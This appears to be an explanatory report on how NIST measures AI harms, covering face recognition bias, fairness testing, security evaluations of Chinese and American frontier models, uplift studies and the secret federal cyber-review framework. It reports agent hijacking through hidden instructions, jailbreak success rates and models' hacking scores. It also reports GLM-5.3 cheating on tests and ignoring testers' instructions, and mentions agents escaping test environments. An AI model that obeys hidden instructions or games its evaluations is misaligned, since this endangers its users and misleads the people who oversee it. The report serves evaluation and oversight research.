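Suppose a stadium compares every visitor with a watchlist of 500 people, all from the visitor's own group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| False matches in a million comparisons | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance that an innocent visitor sets off an alarm | 0.5% | 39% |
| False alarms among 1,000 innocent visitors | 5 | about 390 |

A rate of 0.1% would make the system useless for group B. A competent operator would raise the threshold, and NIST advises setting it for the group with the most false positives. In Grother's example, a casino with 500 known cheats on its list and a false match rate of 1 in a million would get about five false alarms from 10,000 visitors. A higher threshold also makes the system miss more of the people it is looking for.

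The formula does not work for every product. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* explains that a significant minority of search algorithms do more than run N separate comparisons, and some of them keep false alarms steady as the gallery grows. NIST has to test those directly. The same paper shows that the number of false alarms in a group also depends on how many of its members are in the gallery and how often the operator searches for them. If police search for members of one group twice as often, that group gets twice as many false alarms, even if the algorithm's error rates are equal across groups.

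These figures are a limited guide to arrests, because a typical police investigation uses no threshold. An officer submits a picture from a crime scene, and the system returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50. If the culprit isn't in the database, all 50 are wrong, so the false positive rate is 100% for every racial group. Whether anyone is arrested then depends on the officer who looks through the candidates and on the other evidence. The officer's task is hard, because the software has selected the people who look most like the culprit. Grother notes that people are much worse than algorithms at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when tired, untrained or looking at a group they seldom see.

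Police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after face recognition misidentified them. Both men are Black, and cases like theirs are a good reason to look for discrimination. But to calculate the rate of mistaken arrests, researchers would need to know how many searches police made for people of each race, how many led to an arrest, and how many of those arrests were mistaken. NIST's tests do not measure any of these numbers. The 2024 settlement in Williams's case also addressed police conduct rather than the algorithm, barring Detroit's police from arresting anyone on a face recognition result alone.

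### How companies and governments have used the results

Vendors advertise their positions in NIST's tables. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, Idemia said that its algorithm was more than twice as fair as those of its 20 most accurate competitors. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced first place in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios and a "top tier" place for fairness in false positives. This competition is useful because a vendor that boasts about equal error rates has at least some reason to keep them equal. In 2019 Grother and colleagues observed that developers entered the tests mainly to reduce false non-matches, and said they planned to report results in a way that would push developers to equalize false positives too.

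The company also said that customers could be confident of complying with "the most demanding AI regulations in the world". A NIST result cannot support that claim, because NIST tests an algorithm that a developer submits, without the customer's cameras, threshold or staff. Grother describes the benchmarks as neither a certification nor a procurement decision.

Some legislators have written NIST's tests into law. A 2022 Virginia statute allows police to use only face recognition that NIST has evaluated. The algorithm must have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test and shown minimal differences in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender. The 98% requirement limits how often the software misses the right person, but for police use it matters more how often the software offers the wrong one. The requirement on demographic differences is more relevant, but the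 statute sets no numerical limit for "minimal."

An international standard from 2024, ISO/IEC 19795-10, requires two summary measures of this kind, both of which NIST also uses. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The other divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. For groups A and B above, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, so the worst rate is ten times the mean. Whether that ratio is too high is a separate decision, and in 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that nobody had ever formally specified a tolerable difference for any use of biometrics.

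Regulators can also act on harm that has already happened. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after reporting that the chain's system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff had followed customers, accused them of shoplifting and called the police. The FTC learned this from events in the shops, which laboratory benchmarks do not record.

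### Bias that an error rate misses

Schwartz and colleagues (2022) gave a wider account of discrimination in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which NIST issued as Special Publication (SP) 1270. It introduced the division into systemic, statistical and human bias that the AI RMF later adopted, and argued that engineers concentrate on statistical bias because it is the easiest to compute. All three can affect a police face recognition search. Past policing determines whose mugshots are in the gallery, the training data affect the algorithm's error rates, and an officer may trust the first candidate too readily. NIST's face recognition tests measure only the statistical bias.

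SP 1270 identifies difficulties with datasets, testing, and the people who build and use the system. Developers often train and test on whatever data they can get, even when it is poorly suited to the question. The publication recommends considering the whole setting of a system from the design stage onward. Its diagnosis is sound, but it does not provide a procedure that two laboratories could use to measure bias in the same hiring program and get the same result.

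Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA, is NIST's main attempt to measure what happens to people who use an AI system. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, the program pairs people with AI applications in scenarios built around particular risks and observes the results. The pilot used three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application had to discuss television shows without revealing protected information. Meal Planner tested whether an application could adapt its advice to different people, and Pathfinder tested whether it could give accurate information about places and travel.

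Each application goes through three levels of testing. For Meal Planner they might work as follows:

- In model testing, evaluators put prepared questions to the application, such as whether a recipe is safe for someone with celiac disease.
- In red teaming, testers try to make it fail, for instance by steering it toward recommending peanuts to a user with an allergy.
- In field testing, ordinary people plan a week of dinners with it, and evaluators see what it tells them.

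Only the third level, field testing, shows how often a failure occurs in ordinary use. NIST designed it to reveal "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction does good or harm. If the application gave dangerous advice in 30% of red-team sessions and 0.1% of ordinary ones, the developer could use the red-team results to decide what to repair, while a buyer could expect a failure rate of about 0.1%.

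Professional assessors label the conversations, and the testers answer questionnaires. NIST combines the labels and answers in what it calls a measurement tree, which has an overall score at the top and the separate judgments that produced it below. Mark Przybocki of NIST said in GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that this lets evaluators look into the details behind a result. A reader could see, for example, that assessors had found an error that testers missed.

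NIST reported that the five organizations in the pilot submitted seven applications. The main result was NIST's conclusion that all three levels can produce both expert judgments and users' impressions, and that a tree can combine them. With seven applications and three low-stakes scenarios, the pilot could not show how much harm AI does or which groups suffer most of it. NIST has since written a manual for others planning such evaluations, dated September 18, 2026 on its *Search Publications by* page.

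ARIA is also better suited to harms that users can experience directly, such as bad advice, because its testers talk to the application. It is less suited to harms like a screening program's rejection of a tenant, who never talks to the program and may not know it exists. Such programs are still widely used. Dunietz, of NIST's standards group, said in May 2026 that "everyone's still deploying predictive machine learning systems" and that the standards community had barely worked out how to evaluate them before generative AI and agents arrived, GovCIO reported.

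Monitoring AI systems after deployment could catch what advance tests miss. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops with practitioners and a systematic literature review to identify current monitoring practices and remaining challenges, but it does not measure any harm itself.

Some errors are hard to detect because nobody sees what would have happened without them. If the hospital's triage model underrates a heart attack, the patient will probably come back, and the hospital can count the case. But if a landlord's program wrongly rejects a reliable tenant, the landlord never finds out that she would have paid the rent. A monitor who looks only at accepted tenants could record excellent accuracy even if the program turned away hundreds of good applicants. The landlord could find such errors by accepting a small random sample of the people the program would reject, but that costs money and few landlords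 would volunteer.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The coalition led by the National Fair Housing Alliance wants AI 800-2 to give evaluators more help in testing for this kind of harm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which signed the coalition's comment of March 31, 2026, says the comment's two priorities are to make civil rights principles explicit requirements of the guidance and to encourage separate benchmarks for areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice (EPIC, 2026).

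The groups distinguish discrimination in treatment from discrimination in outcome, which need different tests. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule burdens one group much more than others without a good enough reason.

An evaluator could test for disparate treatment by giving a language model 1,000 pairs of loan applications that are identical except that one has a name associated with Black applicants and the other a name associated with white applicants. If the model recommends approval more often for one set of names, race is affecting its advice. To test for disparate impact, the evaluator would use realistic applications that reflect the differences in income and credit history between groups. If the model approved 600 of 1,000 white applicants and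 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, the approval rate for Black applicants would be two-thirds of the rate for white applicants. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, although that figure was never a general rule for lending.

A model could pass the first test and fail the second, for example if it ignored names but gave great weight to postal codes. Failing the second would not prove that the lender broke the law. The lender could argue that postal codes help predict repayment, and an applicant could reply that another model predicts repayment just as well with a smaller gap. The legal doctrine of disparate impact is also disputed. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing them a low priority.

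A useful lending benchmark would need at least four things that a general test of language models lacks:

1. Applications that resemble those a lender receives, including ones that lenders have turned down.
2. A defensible right answer. Lenders know whether approved borrowers repaid, but nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have.
3. Information about race and sex. Lenders must collect it for most mortgages but generally may not ask for it with other loans, so evaluators often have to estimate race from surnames and addresses.
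4. Enough cases in each group. With approval rates near 50%, 200 applications per group give a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points on the gap between two groups. With 1,000 per group it is about ±4.

A housing benchmark would also have to test for steering, which a lending test does not cover. Steering means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race or another protected characteristic, and American law forbids it. An evaluator might ask a rental assistant for advice on behalf of two families with the same budget but different surnames, then compare the neighborhoods it suggests. A test that counted only insults or refusals would miss steering, since both families could get polite and helpful answers.

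The second requirement is the hardest to meet, though face recognition meets it with little effort. The difficulty does not excuse doing nothing, because paired tests for disparate treatment need no record of who repaid a loan. An evaluator only has to change the protected trait, hold everything else constant, and see whether the answer changes. NIST could describe such a test in AI 800-2 without settling any argument about disparate impact.

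As of late 2026, NIST's news list for the Center included neither a final version of AI 800-2 nor a reply to the coalition.

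## How does NIST test advanced models for security risks?

Vendors send NIST their face recognition algorithms because a good ranking helps them sell, but a developer has less to gain from a public report on whether its language model can break into computers. The leading American models run on their developers' own servers, so the Center can test them only with the developers' agreement. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so the Center can test them without permission. Its detailed public assessments are mostly of Chinese models, and American ones appear in them mainly for comparison.

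### Access by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. The Center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* (CAISI was the Center's abbreviation until this fall). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

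Developers often give testers versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Suppose the public version refuses 99 of 100 requests to attack a computer network. Testers who had only that version would learn how well the refusals work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. The Center's staff run the tests, and experts from other agencies may take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which is necessary if the test tasks are secret. The developer alone decides whether to act on the results.

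The 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include all frontier companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three more of these companies have since signed agreements. There is still little public transparency, since NIST's public pages describe only a handful of the evaluations.

### DeepSeek and the lag in months

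In September, NIST (2025) announced that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The Center had compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The widest differences were in security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

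Eric Hartford, who develops open models, called the report a political attack and correctly pointed out that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware. But the hijacking results still matter to a buyer, because an agent that obeys instructions in a stranger's email is a danger to its owner whatever its maker intended.

The Center tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* that it was the most capable Chinese model the Center had assessed up to then. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model lagged behind the frontier by about eight months.

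The Center calculates such a lag by combining a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using a statistical method related to the one in NIST AI 800-3, and then looking for the date when leading American models reached the same level. On its scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model 400 points above it would solve about 91% of them. The lag depends on which benchmarks are included, because a model can be much closer to the frontier in hacking than in mathematics, or the reverse.

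### GLM-5.2

The fullest of the Center's recent reports is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16. The Center ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked the installation by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published. To measure the American models' full ability, it turned off the outer layer of their safeguards, which the public versions have on. These are some of the scores, in percent:

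| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attack code) | 21.4 | not given | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
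| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

ExploitBench distinguishes these models well, while GPQA Diamond barely does because its standard errors are around two points. ExploitBench tests a model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It awards points for each stage the model reaches, from crashing the software to taking control of it.

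GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public programming benchmark and by 36 on the private one. The public benchmark may be contaminated, nearly saturated, or both. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the Center, using its own uncontaminated software benchmark, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how testers presented a request. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak, but it never refused when they simply assigned it ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The Center scored those answers for compliance and detail, not accuracy. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, and the Center treats its results as a lower bound on how easily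 people could misuse the model.

GLM-5.2 did better against hijacking. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it. An automated system that invents new attacks needed more attempts against it than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against the American models. The result from the automated system comes from a single type of attack.

The Center rated GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about equal in hacking to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AISI also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Across its tests, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The agreement between the two institutes is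 reassuring, but their results are not fully independent, because they work closely together and the Center runs some of its benchmarks on AISI's software.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from two kinds of test. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

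The other test used a cyber range, a simulated network that experts build for practice attacks. The range, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable public models did so in six and seven.

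The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders put there on purpose. With only ten attempts and one success, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

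The published scores for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench also differ. The Center's own report, completed two weeks before the joint assessment, gave 21.4% with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint assessment gave 24% without explaining the change. The difference doesn't affect any ranking, but it could determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that its weights would follow only after two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.3 among the Center's publications. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model and reported on October 30 that its ability to develop attack code was more than double that of GLM-5.2, according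 to 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

A test by the security company Irregular makes any such figure harder to interpret. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in multi-stage attacks, but in separate evaluations it broke the testers' instructions and got some correct answers by cheating. A model that ignores the rules of a test may also ignore its user's instructions, so testers should report the cheating rather than silently correct for it.

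### Uplift studies

All these tests measure what a model does when experts give it a task. For biological and chemical weapons, the concern is usually a person who has a model's help but must do the physical work alone, so the relevant quantity is uplift, or how much the model helps that person. On November 24, the Center released a draft guideline on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, with the notice *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026).

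An uplift study resembles a drug trial. Researchers recruit people similar to the attackers they worry about, such as science graduates who have never worked in a laboratory, and randomly assign them to two groups. The treatment group may use the AI system and the internet, while the control group may use only the internet. Both groups get the same amount of time to do the same task, which must be harmless but require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon.

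The researchers also decide beforehand what to measure. They could record how many people finish, how many steps each completes or how long the task takes, or have experts grade the work without knowing who had AI. If the task is so hard that nobody in either group finishes, the success rates are uninformative, but the groups may still differ in how many steps they complete.

Suppose 100 novices take part:

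| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 50 |
| Finished the task | 10 | 20 |
| Success rate | 20% | 40% |

The uplift is 20 percentage points, and AI has doubled the success rate. The margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 50) ≈ 17.5 points

so the true uplift is probably between about 2 and 38 points. The study gives fairly good evidence that the AI system helps, and poor evidence of how much.

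Suppose that only 14 people in the AI group had finished. The uplift would be 8 points with a margin of error of about 17, so zero would be well within the range. A company might announce that its model provides "no significant uplift", even though the same data would be compatible with a model that doubles the success rate. The researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an uplift of 8 points.

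A model might answer 90% of written questions about the task correctly whether it helped 10 more people succeed, 4 more or none. If a free online textbook explains the task just as well, the control group will do equally well without AI. A novice may also fail because of clumsy hands or a contaminated sample, which no written answer can fix. But a model with a mediocre quiz score could help a great deal if it is good at spotting a beginner's mistakes.

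One large trial suggests that the distinction matters in practice. In 2025, when leading models were already outscoring specialists on a written virology test, the research group Active Site gave 153 novices a set of laboratory tasks. Of the participants with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Current models are also considerably more capable than those in the trial.

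That last problem affects every uplift study. Recruiting people and watching them work takes months, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Benchmarks take days, so it makes sense to use a quiz as a first screen. An expensive trial is probably unnecessary if a model cannot answer the questions at all, but it becomes urgent if the model answers them very well.

### A chemistry benchmark and a vocabulary for attacks

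DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October, is a screen of this kind. Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, developed it with the Center under a February 2025 research agreement, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. Earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests, which models recognize more easily.

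Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognized that a question had a possible harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale had expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer can act on that finding by retraining the model's refusals. The accuracy figure is harder to interpret as a measure of danger. A novice who cannot tell which answers are correct may get little help from them, or may be able to check them against a textbook. Scale describes DualChem as a way to study uplift for novices, but studying that uplift would require a trial with novices.

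NIST also classifies attacks on AI systems, as distinct from attacks that people carry out with AI's help. In a draft report of November 9, NIST (2026) sorts these attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they occur, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge of the system. An attacker who wants a company's AI agent to leak documents might corrupt its training data months in advance, or hide an instruction in an email that the agent will read. These attacks have the same goal but need different defenses, such as checking training data for the first and checking emails for the second. The new draft concentrates on agents, and NIST is taking comments until December 18. The taxonomy helps laboratories that report a "hijacking" rate make sure they mean the same thing, but it does not measure how common or successful any attack is.

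The Center also advises developers on such risks in two further documents. In NIST AI 800-1, a draft guideline on misuse of powerful general-purpose models, it advises them to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk before release, and watch for misuse afterward. The second draft dates from January 2025, and NIST's list for the Center in late 2026 included no final version. This fall the Center published key practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. During that period the public usually doesn't know that the model exists, but a capable agent can already do damage if it gets out of its test environment.

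### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump has given an intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), the decisive role in assessing models' hacking ability. His order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The process had to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

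Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. A May draft of the order had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

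Trump also ruled out reading these provisions as creating a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it creates. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls the result a de facto licensing system. The administration has already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. This gives some support to Conner's description, since companies that remember it may be reluctant to decline a review. However, the order provides no penalty for declining, and a developer can still release a model without an approval document.

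NIST has a small role in this process. The lead agencies must consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, and the May draft did not include even that role. NIST does not set the threshold or decide whether a model crosses it. The order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, however. The Center still handles biological and chemical testing under its own agreements, as well as unclassified evaluations and the public reports on Chinese models. Developers might give the Center less time and access if they come to see the NSA's review as more important, though there is no evidence so far that they have.

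### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Axios also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with invited companies. The White House said it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they now rely largely on memory.

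The public knows the framework's contents only through people at those meetings. They told reporters for an August article, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either. During the review, the government is to keep models in highly secure environments, limit which employees can use them and log every access. Officials from several offices take part. The framework excludes open models, so it would not cover GLM-5.3 or an American equivalent, regardless of hacking ability. A September article, also titled Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adds that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release. A breach at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had just drawn attention to the lack of such a process.

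Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that the legal group Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies for the records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government quickly handed over 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. A coalition of groups from the left and the right also called for the framework's publication. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News (2026), and on October 13, according to Conner. Nothing public since then suggests that the White House has released it.

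### Secrecy and checking

There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. If the NSA published its test tasks, they could end up in models' training data and make the results unreliable. The tasks might also reveal flaws that the agency knows about and attackers could use. Companies will probably share more with the government if they trust it to protect their trade secrets.

Measurement science still depends on other people being able to find mistakes. A British institute could test GLM-5.2 and reach a similar result, and anyone can compare the two ExploitBench scores that disagree. If the NSA made an equivalent error with a closed American model, a developer might hold back a harmless product for a month, or release a dangerous one because of a reassuring score, and no outsider could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects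 in particular that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it.

Secrecy can also favor large companies. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), smaller labs objected that a small developer that wasn't at the August meetings cannot plan for a threshold it has never seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Their exclusion matters less if the framework does not apply to open models, but developers would need to read it to be sure. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Nobody has shown corruption in this case, but every testing program makes mistakes.

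The reasons for secrecy apply much more to the test tasks than to the framework. Knowing how long a review lasts, who qualifies as a trusted partner or how to contest a decision would not help anyone train a model to pass the tests or break into a network. The order allows the benchmarking process to be classified but does not require the White House to withhold the rest. NIST's own tests of models on unpublished data show that an agency can keep the questions secret and still publish its procedures, scores and margins of error.

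Even the classified part could have outside checks. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the NSA's evaluations before the agencies make a final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessment would take time, and the review lasts only 30 days. The assessor could instead repeat a sample of past evaluations after the models' release and publish how often its results matched the NSA's, without disclosing the tasks.

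## How has NIST's attention shifted between present harms and security risks since 2023?

NIST's AI work has moved toward security since 2023, starting before President Trump returned to office. His administration then removed both "safety" and "fairness" from several NIST documents. NIST continued its work on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons under the name of security, but it did not rename its work on fairness and has added little to it.

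### Executive Order 14110

President Biden covered both kinds of risk in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. In its opening passages the White House wrote that irresponsible uses of AI had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities" and caused new types of harmful discrimination. Biden gave NIST 270 days for its main tasks, which Covington (2023) lists:

- a companion to the AI RMF;
- a companion to the Secure Software Development Framework, NIST's guide to writing software with fewer security flaws;
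- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing what AI systems can do;
- guidelines for red-teaming.

The first task led to the Generative AI Profile, which includes harmful bias among its twelve risks. Biden asked NIST to focus the benchmarks on capabilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. His definition of red-teaming included looking for both discriminatory outputs and ways to misuse a system. A red team following it could have tested whether a chatbot gave worse loan advice to people with certain names, and whether it would provide instructions for a computer virus.

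Even then, NIST's work was split unevenly between present harms and security risks. NIST had to write its safety and security guidelines with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, according to Lawfare. Biden gave most of his detailed instructions on discrimination to other departments, such as Justice, Labor, and Housing and Urban Development.

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center, in the same week. NIST said the institute would work with other agencies on evaluating AI's "capabilities, limitations, risks and impacts", a description broad enough to cover both present harms and security risks. In its first year, though, the institute mostly made testing agreements with developers, evaluated models and drafted advice on misuse. In May 2024, the Information Technology Laboratory started ARIA, which observes how AI applications affect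 their users. By mid-2024, NIST divided the work roughly as it does now.

### From "Society and Technology" to "Safety & Security"

NIST also set up a consortium so that companies, universities and nonprofits could contribute to the institute's work. The founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), lists 17 areas of expertise that members might bring, including AI safety and red-teaming as well as AI fairness, responsible AI and socio-technical methodologies. None of the consortium's nine tasks was specifically about discrimination. One was to develop benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, and another was to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology".

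Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the consortium's first workshop that November. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), she writes that NIST proposed several working groups there, including Society and Technology, which would deal with standards and putting the AI RMF into practice. She asked NIST to have every group take up civil society's concerns, because discrimination can appear in evaluations, red-teaming and synthetic content. She writes that NIST didn't do this, and that the Society and Technology group became the Safety & Security group.

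This is one participant's recollection, published a year and a half later, and Oduro does not explain why NIST made the change. The new name does not prove that NIST dropped the subject, since the institute published the Generative AI Profile the following summer. But her account is useful evidence about timing, because she dates the start of the shift to the Biden years, when, in her view, NIST often dealt inadequately with bias and discrimination. Civil society groups wrote to the Commerce Department about NIST's priorities in March 2024, three months after House members had sent NIST a letter raising their own doubts.

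### Britain drops bias

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but left the institute in place. Three days later he signed an order calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In February, Vice President JD Vance said at a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

Days after the summit, Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. When the institute opened in 2023, it named societal impacts as one of its subjects. Fortune (2025) reports that the government explicitly ended the institute's focus on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. Oduro quotes the British statement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and will instead study the most serious risks.

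It is hard to attribute the American shift to Trump's politics alone, because Britain's center-left government made a similar choice a month before NIST changed its consortium agreement. But British ministers presented their change as a way to focus on the most serious dangers, while American officials talked more about freeing industry and removing ideology.

Britain's new remit also does not separate present harms from future risks. It includes crime, and people already use AI to make sexual images of children, a harm that Oduro accepts a security agenda can cover. British ministers were freer to choose because their institute is part of a government department and has no statutory duties of its own, whereas Congress has ordered NIST to support tests for bias.

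### The consortium agreement of March 2025

In March 2025 NIST sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. Wired broke the story, which EMEA Tribune reprinted as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". It also removed mention of developing tools to trace where content comes from and to label synthetic content. The new agreement required one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America’s global AI position".

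The request about ideology followed from Trump's January order, and there is a reasonable case for it. If millions of students ask a chatbot about tax policy and it consistently makes one party's arguments sound better, it could influence elections without anyone noticing. Researchers can measure such a slant, for instance by asking the chatbot for the best arguments on each side and having readers from both parties rate them. Studies have found political bias that affects conservatives and liberals. Wired cites a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation algorithm was more likely to show users right-leaning views.

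But a test for ideological bias cannot replace a test for fairness. A model could describe both parties' tax plans evenhandedly and still recommend job applicants less often if their names are common among Black Americans.

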